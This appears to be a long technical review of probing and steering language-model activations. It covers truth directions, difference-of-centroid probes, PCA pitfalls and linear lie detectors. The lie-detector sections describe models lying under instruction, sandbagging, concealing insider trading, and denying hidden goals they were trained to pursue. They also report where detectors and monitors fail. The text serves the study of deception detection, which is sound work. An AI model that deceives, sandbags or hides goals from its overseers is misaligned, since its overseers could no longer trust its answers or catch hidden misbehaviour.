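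Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar change in Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model with 32 layers. From layer 4, a probe trained on city statements classified new ones almost perfectly, but between layers 4 and 10 it ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers it worked on both kinds. Putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also changed the fitted direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one fitted without the question.

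A larger model doesn't guarantee alignment either. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the published results with classifiers that use only a statement's letters and words. When trained on city statements, Marks and Tegmark's probe correctly labelled 75% of the negated ones in the 13B model but 37% in the 70B model, which is worse than guessing.

Garg also found that wording alone predicts the truth of the number comparisons with 97% to 99% accuracy. All the numbers lie between 51 and 99, so a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. Separation within those datasets is therefore weak evidence about truth. But probes trained on both kinds of number comparison reached 97% on Spanish translations, where the wording classifier scored 49%. That transfer is much stronger evidence for a shared direction.

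### The difference of centroids

To turn the separation into a direction, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the centroid of the false statements from that of the true ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

After subtracting the overall mean from each feature vector h, they estimated the probability that a statement is true as

p(true) = σ(θ·h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

They call this a mass-mean probe. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, they add a correction for the way the samples spread:

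p(true) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

Σ is the covariance of the samples around their own class centroids. The corrected probe is the same as linear discriminant analysis.

The usual alternative, logistic regression, adjusts a direction to predict the labels as well as possible. When a flat boundary can separate the classes, continued training moves the boundary towards the one with the widest gap between it and the nearest samples on either side. This direction can differ from the difference of centroids even when both classify every sample correctly.

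Suppose the true statements lie at (9, 2), (7, 4), (3, −4) and (1, −2), and the false ones at (−1, 2), (−3, 4), (−7, −4) and (−9, −2). The centroids are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), so the two classes differ on average only in the horizontal direction. Within each class, some other property spreads the samples mainly along the rising diagonal.

| Method | Direction | Distance from the boundary to the nearest sample |
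|---|---|---|
| Difference of centroids | (10, 0) | 1.0 |
| With covariance correction | (2.8, −2.2) | 2.0 |
| Logistic regression | (1, −1) | 2.1 |

Logistic regression tilts its direction by 45 degrees to reduce interference from the other property. This makes the boundary safer but gives a worse direction for moving samples. Adding (10, 0) to the false centroid moves it to the true centroid. If the false centroid instead moves along logistic regression's direction, (1, −1), until it has the same score as the true centroid, it ends up at (0, −5), which is lower than every sample in the example.

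Marks and Tegmark proved that, given unlimited data from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ, where θ is the difference between the class centroids. The factor Σ⁻¹ tilts the direction to improve classification, so θ alone gives a candidate direction for truth without that tilt.

### Shifting false statements towards true

Marks and Tegmark tested the directions on Spanish translations. The prompt contained two labelled translations and then a new one for the model to label. They changed the group of feature vectors at the end of the statement that the copying experiment had identified, adding the direction for false statements and subtracting it for true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false training statement gave the same probe score as the average true one. For the difference of centroids, the scaled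 length is the distance between the centroids.

They measured the effect of the shift using the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If this average is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.3, it covers 0.9 of the 1.2 gap and scores 0.75. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labels shifted false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Each cell below gives the score for shifting false statements towards true, followed by the score for shifting true statements towards false.

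| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, centroids | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
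| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

In the four rows for probes trained on true and false statements, the difference of centroids had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. The gap was widest in the 13B model, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Classification accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of which direction would change the answer.

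The shifts show that the separation affects later layers, which the scatter plots alone could not show. They also show that a direction computed from city statements changes how the model classifies statements about Spanish words.

Adding negations to the training data made the city direction more effective, as we would expect if the negations cancelled out associations. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made the resulting direction much less effective in the 13B model, even though it made the probe more accurate. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

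### What the shifts leave open about truth

The last row of the table casts doubt on calling the direction "truth". Marks and Tegmark computed the direction in that row from text that makes no true or false claims, and as a probe it did worse than chance on some of the factual datasets. Yet in the 13B model it covered 70% of the distance from false to true. In the 70B model it moved false statements further towards TRUE than three of the four directions trained on true and false statements did.

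The choice of test statements may explain this, because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish translations. Shifting negated translations, for which the correlation is −0.89, would better separate the two explanations, but the published table covers only plain translations. Probes trained on city statements and their negations also work on negated translations, which is some evidence that probability is not the whole explanation.

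Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable" using simple, uncontroversial statements. A widely believed falsehood would separate truth from common belief, but they deliberately left such statements out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues more generally that steering identifies a way to change a model's behaviour. To show that the direction is the model's own variable for a concept, researchers would also need evidence that it works in new settings and affects that concept specifically.

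Later interventions support the idea that shifting a model's activations along such a direction can change its answers, though the results vary by model and task. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) steered four newer models along differences between centroids, using claims from eight datasets. When the prompt contained no background text, the shift reversed at least 98% of answers in three of the models, except on one dataset where it reversed 71% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. In the fourth model, Qwen3-4B, it reversed between 45% and 100%. These figures are best cases because they come from the layer and steering strength that reversed the most answers.

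A strong enough push in any direction might disturb a model, so steering experiments need control directions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used them when steering a model along a learned direction for answer correctness. Random directions changed the error rate by only 0.8 percentage points, and directions at right angles to the learned one changed it by 0.3 points.

Steering has a much weaker effect when the model must produce a fact instead of judging a statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted a general direction to many kinds of truth together and specialised directions to single kinds. They then measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer to a factual question over a wrong one. Steering along the specialised directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while steering along the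 general direction lowered them by about 7%. Yet the general direction classified statements of every kind well, so a direction can detect falsehoods well without helping to correct them.

A model can also represent truth without using it in its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using statements with and without negation. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in all of them, but several models used it in their answers only after that training. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered the truth perfectly. Steering in either direction produced no truthful answers on a group of trials where the model had never answered truthfully.

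### City facts and open-domain claims

A clear separation can also depend on how uniform the statements are. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to label statements "True" or "False" under three instructions. One told it to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the model's accuracy was 97% under the honest and neutral instructions and 10% under the deceptive one.

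Long and colleagues applied PCA to the feature vectors at the last token before the answer. Under all three instructions, true and false city statements began to separate at layer 8 and were almost linearly separable by layer 14. This separation could reflect either the truth of the statement or the answer the model is about to give. When a model gives the opposite answer nearly every time, splitting the samples by truth or by answer produces almost the same two groups. Long and colleagues did not intervene on the features, so their plots can't show which of the two the model represents there.

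In PCA plots of two open-domain datasets, true and false statements overlapped completely. One dataset contained general claims such as "Bananas are believed to be one of the oldest fruits in the world", and the other contained claims about particular people and things. Long and colleagues explain that when sentences vary more, differences in wording dominate the leading components, so the plot can fail to separate true from false statements even if the features distinguish them.

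The labels may have contributed too. Under the neutral instruction, the model labelled only about 75% of the open-domain statements correctly, so the colours of many points may have conflicted with the model's own assessment. But at least some of the information was present, because probes trained on simple statements and their negations still worked across 14 other datasets, including the two open-domain ones.

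In LLaMA-2-13B, the first component of the city statements separated true from false statements in these same open-domain datasets. Marks and Tegmark derived that axis from uniform data and then applied it to the varied data, whereas Long and colleagues derived their axes from the varied data itself. The models and token positions also differ, but the comparison suggests projecting varied statements onto an axis from simpler ones before concluding that the true and false ones do not separate.

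### A first component that measured length

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (August 2026) found that the main axis of a PCA plot had little to do with meaning. Lee had Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The statements, such as "This sentence is false", were based on 17 philosophical cases.

At layer 12, the first principal component of the feature vectors held 92.2% of the variance. But a statement's position on this axis had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of its feature vector, so the axis showed scale rather than any of the four categories.

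This can happen when all the vectors point in roughly the same direction but differ in length. Suppose the samples are (10, 1), (10, −1), (30, 1) and (30, −1), and the sign of the second number marks the class. The first principal component is horizontal, accounts for 99% of the variance and shows only length. Scaling every vector to length 1 gives about (0.995, 0.100), (0.995, −0.100), (0.999, 0.033) and (0.999, −0.033). The first component is now vertical and separates the classes.

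When Lee scaled the real vectors this way, the first component's share fell from 92.2% to 26.1%, so no single axis dominated any more. Lee used this figure only to check the effect of scale. Unlike the result in the small example, it doesn't show that the categories had become visible. Correlating each plotted axis with vector length takes little work and would catch the same problem in other plots.

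The four categories did not form separate clusters at any of the four depths Lee plotted, but a linear probe could partly distinguish coherent statements from the rest. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two groups so that 0.5 is chance, was 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers given only the wording reached at most 0.52. Lee kept all versions of a case together in either the training or the test data, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a reworded statement. It might still have learned some difference other than coherence, because Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control for a problematic one.

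True and false statements may look like a single cloud even when plotted along the best direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. They plotted the feature vectors along the probe's direction and the direction of greatest remaining variance, and could hardly tell the true statements from the false ones, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.82. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC means their averages are only about 1.3 standard deviations apart, close enough for the two groups to look like one.

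## Lie detectors: directions that separate the samples for the wrong reason

A direction that separates true statements from false ones might also reveal when a language model is lying. Researchers usually call a response a lie, rather than an honest mistake, if the model asserts something it believes to be false. They take its belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing encourages it to lie.

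### A direction and a threshold

To build a simple lie detector, researchers collect a model's feature vectors for honest and deceptive responses and fit a direction that separates them, using logistic regression or the difference of centroids. They score each new response by its dot product with that direction, often averaged over the response's tokens, and flag the response if the score exceeds a threshold. A histogram of the scores, with honest and deceptive responses in different colours, plots the samples against a single class direction.

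Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) use simple training examples in which the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the same factual statement follows either instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the fit leaves out the last five tokens, so it can't use whether the statement is true. Because the responses are identical in both classes, the direction can only separate the effects of the two instructions. Researchers hope it also separates honest responses from lies in other settings.

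Most studies report AUROC, which here measures how well the scores rank lies above honest responses. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank honest responses above lies. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector used mostly on honest text needs a strict one to limit false alarms. Suppose 98 of 100 honest responses score 0, the other two score 10, and all 100 lies score 5. The AUROC is 0.98. A threshold of 4 catches every lie with 2% false alarms, but any threshold that keeps false alarms to 1% catches none.

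Real detectors can have a milder form of this problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a detector for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

### Characters who deny the facts

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested detectors on 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They used three models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 responses. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's usual answer, even if it matched the character's beliefs.

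In this dataset, every true answer followed an assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a detector could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues put both the true and false answers after the same character prompt and scored them again.

They also suspected that detectors fail to separate truth from obedience. Developers train models to be honest and to follow instructions, so true answers are usually obedient too. A separate test reversed this link. The prompt requested 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the test compared the detector's scores for "(13)", which is true but disobedient, and "[11]", which is false but obedient. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

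| Training examples | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Same facts, honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
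| New detector | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The detectors trained on instructions and on replies to "Did you lie?" fell below chance once the prompt no longer gave away the answer. In that test, both answers followed the character prompt, and the true ones were inserted text that the model had not written under that prompt. Inserted text alone doesn't explain the failure, because the "Did you lie?" detector reached 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt, even though the model had not written the false answers under that prompt.

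The new detector is trained on true and false statements, their negations, and questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always answer "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled honest and "No" a lie. Answering these questions truthfully means disobeying the instruction, so including them weakens the link between truth and obedience in the training data, much as negated statements cancelled out associations in Marks and Tegmark's data.

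A perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising after such training. The characters are a better test, and the wrong-answer instructions account for only part of the improvement on them. An older detector, trained on bare statements about cities and Spanish words, scored 0.607 on Llama when both answers followed the character prompt. Reading the feature vector at the end of the response instead of at the statement's last token raised the score to 0.898. Putting the statements into a chat lowered it to 0.885, and adding the wrong-answer instructions raised it to about 0.976.

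The new detector averaged at least 0.900 on all three models, but it scored only 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3 when both answers followed the wizard's prompt. Obedience can't be the only confound, because the "Did you lie?" detector on Gemma 4 scored 0.990 on the obedience test but 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. It also scored 1.000 on two other tests, one that reversed the link between truth and likelihood and one that reversed the link between truth and a character's private beliefs.

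### Honest text that looks deceptive

Detectors can also fail by flagging harmless text. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' detectors for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on instructions and one on role-play. The test responses were false or deceptive on the surface but were not meant to fool anyone.

Both detectors flagged 87% to 100% of the responses in four tasks: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, and an actor reciting a scripted excuse. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play detector flagged 96% of responses and the instruction detector flagged 4%.

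Whether some of these are errors depends on what the detector is for. Gupta and colleagues label the peasant's answers honest because the character doesn't know they are wrong. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, an answer is a lie that the detector should catch if it contradicts what the assistant knows. The recital is a clearer failure, since an actor reading out an excuse isn't asserting it. The low rates for translation suggest that deceptive content alone doesn't trigger the detectors and that the framing matters.

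### Different lies, different directions

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether a single direction could detect every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 detectors on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. Across ten test datasets, the generic instruction to be honest or deceptive gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised detector for each dataset gave 0.797, which is an upper limit because they used the test results to choose.

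In new scenarios written for each kind of deception, the matching detector beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Scores from the detectors for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, so the 16 detectors probably represent fewer than 16 distinct directions.

In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to downplay certain information. Asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, it truthfully said yes. The generic detector flagged this answer, but the detector for overt lies did not. The truthful answer went against the spirit of the instructions, so the false alarm may have the same cause as the failures on the obedience test.

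A pooled score can hide poor performance on a rare kind of lie. The detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models. When the researchers separated the lies by origin, the detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on lies told under an added instruction to lie, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous ones. Fewer than one lie in ten was spontaneous, so spontaneous lies barely affected the pooled scores.

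Some detectors score honest replies as more deceptive than lies when the lies are of an unfamiliar kind. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested Mistral Small 3.1 on questions about hazardous topics, where the lies were denials of knowledge the model had. One detector appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and read the features at the end of the reply. When trained on other data, it had AUROCs of 0.42 and 0.12 at two layers. When trained on half of this dataset and tested on the rest, it reached 0.94 and 0.95. The features could therefore separate the two groups, but the direction learned from the other data was the wrong one.

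### Choosing among principal components

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find directions that transfer better. They trained a detector for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play and tested it on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and reports that conceal insider trading. They reduced the role-play features to 100 principal components, then looked for a small set of components to train the detector on.

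A search that used labelled examples of the new deception needed only 8 to 15 components, chosen one at a time by how much each improved the AUROC. Without those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe how the role-play examples at the two ends of each component differed and rate how well that difference should carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 components with the highest rating.

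| Components used | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The components the language model chose closed 78% of the gap for the reports and 25% for sandbagging. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse, as did those the role-play detector weighted most heavily. Components that look useful in the training data may therefore be specific to that setting. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the chosen components, so their descriptions of what the components represent are untested.

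### Finding horses without training on horses

Image models have the same problem. Researchers often fit a direction to a visual concept, such as "horse" or "building", and judge it by how accurately it classifies new images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how little that accuracy guarantees. They studied 148 concepts in ResNet50, with this procedure for each:

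1. Fit a direction that separates 50 images with horses from 50 without.
2. Apply it to more images without horses and collect 50 that it mistakes for horses.
3. Fit a second direction that separates those 50 mistakes from the original 50 images without horses.
4. Test both directions on new images, with and without horses.

No image used to fit the second direction contains a horse, so the direction can only reflect features that tend to accompany or resemble horses, such as a pasture. Yet these false-positive directions classified the real concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary directions. The average cosine between a concept's false-positive and ordinary directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for two related concepts, sink and toilet.

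Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the ordinary directions rely heavily on correlated features. The cosine is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they used the first direction to select the images for fitting the second. Even if the first direction had responded partly to random noise, the selected images would have had similar noise, and the second direction would have recovered some of that noise.

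A second test, which avoids this circularity, replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing would score 50%. For directions computed as a difference of centroids, it fell from 80.4% to 53.5%. Directions fitted to match the object's outline did worse on the original images, at 63.3%, but better on the altered ones, at 59.0%.

More training images improved the accuracy of logistic regression but not that of the difference of centroids. An average gives little weight to a rare counterexample, such as a horse on a beach. The difference of centroids changed the outputs of Marks and Tegmark's models more effectively than logistic regression did, but it includes every feature that differs on average between the two groups, even if that feature isn't part of the concept.

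### Controls for correlated features

Matched pairs are one way to keep a correlate out of a direction. If true and false answers follow the same prompt equally often, the prompt can't predict the label. When no exact match is possible, it helps to change the context so that the correlate goes with the opposite label, as the wrong-answer instructions do. Researchers can't use the correlates they balance in training as an independent test, so they must hold some out. They can then use harmless lookalikes, such as the recital, to measure how often the detector responds to surface features.

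Wording is hard to control because lies and honest answers usually differ in content. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a case in which the two can be identical: "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. In the hazardous-question dataset for Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, while most honest answers were not. A rule that only checked for a denial separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916.

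Al Zami and colleagues took one of their directions from role-play in which some characters hid what they knew and others were honest. On this dataset, it flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. They then kept only responses that used exactly the same sentence, 78 lies and 112 honest answers, and compared their detectors with 1,000 random directions. The central 95% of the random directions had AUROCs of up to 0.733. The three main role-play directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, so some random directions did at least as well.

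A direction meant to capture knowledge itself came from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places. The same denials were inserted after both sets, and the direction was the difference between the two centroids. On the identical sentences, this direction scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, above the random ranges for both models. It scored just above the range for Qwen and inside it for Gemma, which had only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so the topic could account for some of the separation.

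Al Zami and colleagues also compared six detectors across several kinds of lie, with thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.

### What the best detectors achieve

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results by applying matching on a large scale. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, controlled for length and split equally between lies and honest responses. In many transcripts, the model first gives a true or false answer, and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" The model replies "Yes" or "No", and all four combinations occur. "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, so neither the first answer nor the reply predicts the label by itself.

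At test time, they often insert "Yes" and "No" after the same question and subtract one score from the other, which removes anything the context adds equally to both. Two of their four detector designs combine features from several layers and many tokens, so these two are more complex than a single direction. On a test of whether AI agents were secretly pursuing a second task, their best detector had an AUROC of 0.987, and the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agents' actions had 0.977.

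Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models that they or others had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one had it. The detector separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. A monitor reading only the denials could not have separated them. For each of the eight models, they plotted the scores of honest and false denials with a line at the 2% false-alarm threshold, which makes the overlap visible.

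The detector's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. A simpler method did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with the detector's 0.908. It involved asking the model whether it had told the truth and comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial.

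Some of the remaining failures may come from uncertainty about what the model believes. One model promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free users. With thresholds that allowed 2% false alarms, the detector caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free users, the model may not believe it has the goal of promoting the provider. They offer a similar explanation for the mathematics model, whose AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

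## A network that computes two features while the plot shows one

It is hard to tell why a lie detector has failed, because nobody can be certain what the language model believes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) avoided this kind of uncertainty in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training small networks on tasks they designed. They knew what each network had to compute, so they could check how much of that computation a plot of the features would show.

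### One easy output and one hard one

Their first network had 32 binary inputs, four hidden layers and two outputs. The easy output copies one input bit. The hard output is the parity of four other bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The remaining inputs are noise. (An appendix gives 64 inputs, with the easy bit repeated on four of them, and reports that the repetition made little difference.)

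Flipping any one of the four bits changes the parity, so no single bit predicts it and the network has to combine the bits nonlinearly. By the end of training, the network got both outputs right on all the held-out inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much each feature contributed to the variance of the penultimate layer, which had 64 units. They predicted the feature vectors from the value of one feature alone, using linear regression, and calculated

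R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance)

The two features varied independently, so their shares did not overlap. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports a share of over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one.

On a plot of the first two principal components, the samples formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy bit, with both parities mixed together in each. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network just copies a bit. The parity was visible on the third component. When the researchers trained networks with two, three or four easy features, the parity moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components respectively. With one easy feature, t-SNE separated the parities clearly. With four, the parity would have been hard to spot on the t-SNE map if the points had not had different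 shapes for odd and even.

### Why parity takes up less variance

Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. When the researchers trained a network on parity alone and added the easy output later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, perhaps because the network learned the rarer ones later. Learning parity can also widen the gap. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew most while the network was improving at parity.

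The other cause is that a network can build a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, two networks might each compute the parity of two bits, X and Y, with two hidden units. The first network's units detect "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", and it outputs 1 if either unit is on. The second network's units detect "at least one" and "not both", and it outputs 1 if both units are on.

| X, Y | Parity | First network's units | Second network's units |
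|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Both networks compute only parity, but it explains just a third of the variance in each. The rest comes from differences between inputs with the same parity. The first network separates (1, 0) from (0, 1), and the second separates (0, 0) from (1, 1).

To include such by-products, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by the 16 possible patterns of the four parity bits. A large gap remained when the network had learned both outputs together, but it disappeared when the network had learned parity first. The two causes together therefore seem to account for the gap. But the measure is biased toward parity, because the 16 patterns explained more variance than the easy bit did even in an untrained network. Some of the variance it counts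 may play no part in computing parity.

### Transformers, image networks and reversals

Lampinen and colleagues found similar gaps in transformers that read a sequence of letters and answered eight questions about it. Near the output, simpler features and features that the model had to report earlier in its answer generally accounted for more variance. At the end of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, features that involved more letters tended to account for more variance.

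The number of values a feature can take also affects how much variance it accounts for. In transformers trained on English sentences from a small grammar, a noun's identity accounted for much more of the variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural.

The image networks were trained to name the colour, texture and shape of an object. In plain convolutional networks, colour was the easiest to learn and took up the most variance. In ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, shape took up the most, although they also learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained three objects, the ResNets were biased towards colour and texture over shape. Further tests suggest that the extra objects were the main reason. Reducing the ten possible answers to two weakened the bias towards shape, and adding two objects that were irrelevant to the task reversed it.

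Some small networks also came to favour the hard feature slightly when the researchers combined dropout with certain training algorithms. These reversals make a plot difficult to correct afterwards, because simple features are not always the inflated ones.

### A small feature with a large effect

To test whether the network used the directions they had found, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the predicted feature vectors for a feature's two values and added multiples of it to every test sample. Shifting samples along the easy direction could flip the easy output for every sample without changing any parity output. Much smaller shifts along the parity direction could flip every parity output without changing the easy output, though extremely large shifts disturbed the easy output too.

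Suppose the penultimate layer is (3a, b), where a is 1 or −1 depending on the easy bit, and b is 1 or −1 depending on the parity. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total. If the final layer has weights (1, 0) for the easy output and (0, 3) for the parity output, both logits are always 3 or −3, and the network is equally confident about both. The activations have to move by more than 3 to flip the easy output, but by just over 1 to flip the parity output.

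Here, each logit's variance is its feature's variance times the square of the feature's weight. Feature variance leaves out the weight, so it can't measure how important a feature is to the output.

Language models can also depend on low-variance directions. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected the features in the middle layers of GPT-2 onto their leading principal components and measured the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between.

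| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Without the remaining 0.1% of the variance, perplexity was 145 instead of 47. The projection covered several layers, so errors could build up from one to the next, and the figures don't measure the importance of any single direction. Researchers still use variance as a standard for importance. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for finding the concepts a network relies on, defines a concept's true importance in its synthetic tests as the share of the features' variance that the concept causes.

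Variance helps predict what a new classifier will learn from a network's features. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the finished network's features to predict a label that the easy bit and the parity predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy bit, which had the higher variance. A probe fitted to correlated properties could likewise favour the one with higher variance.

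### Networks that look alike and networks that work alike

The 2025 follow-up examines how this affects comparisons between networks. Researchers often compare networks using representational similarity analysis, which lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each network's feature space and then correlates the two lists. By this measure, a network trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard features could look less similar to one another than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs.

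The two small parity networks in the table above do the same. Their lists of distances have a correlation of −0.79. The list for a third network, which just copies X and Y into its two units, has a correlation of −0.32 with each of theirs. Each parity network therefore looks more like the copying network than like the other parity network.

Neuroscientists use the same analysis to compare artificial networks with brains. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a close match might mean only that both systems represent the same easy features strongly.

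Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the geometry of the hidden features can change in a network with two linear layers without changing the function the network computes. The second layer can undo any invertible change to the hidden features, as in Beggas's stretched feature space. In one of their examples, the hidden features of a set of items form the outline of an elephant, while the network still places every item correctly in a hierarchy.

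Braun and colleagues also found conditions under which the geometry does reflect the task. The training data completely determine the similarities between a network's feature vectors if it solves the task with the smallest possible weights, or if it minimises the combined size of its hidden features and output weights. A network needs such task-specific features to tolerate noise in its weights, but not to perform well on new data or tolerate noisy inputs.

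Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, as the extreme case. A toy version that handles only multiplication encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying these encrypted values gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. Encrypting 8, the product of 2 and 4, also gives 17. Full schemes can carry out any such calculation, step by step, on values designed to look meaningless.

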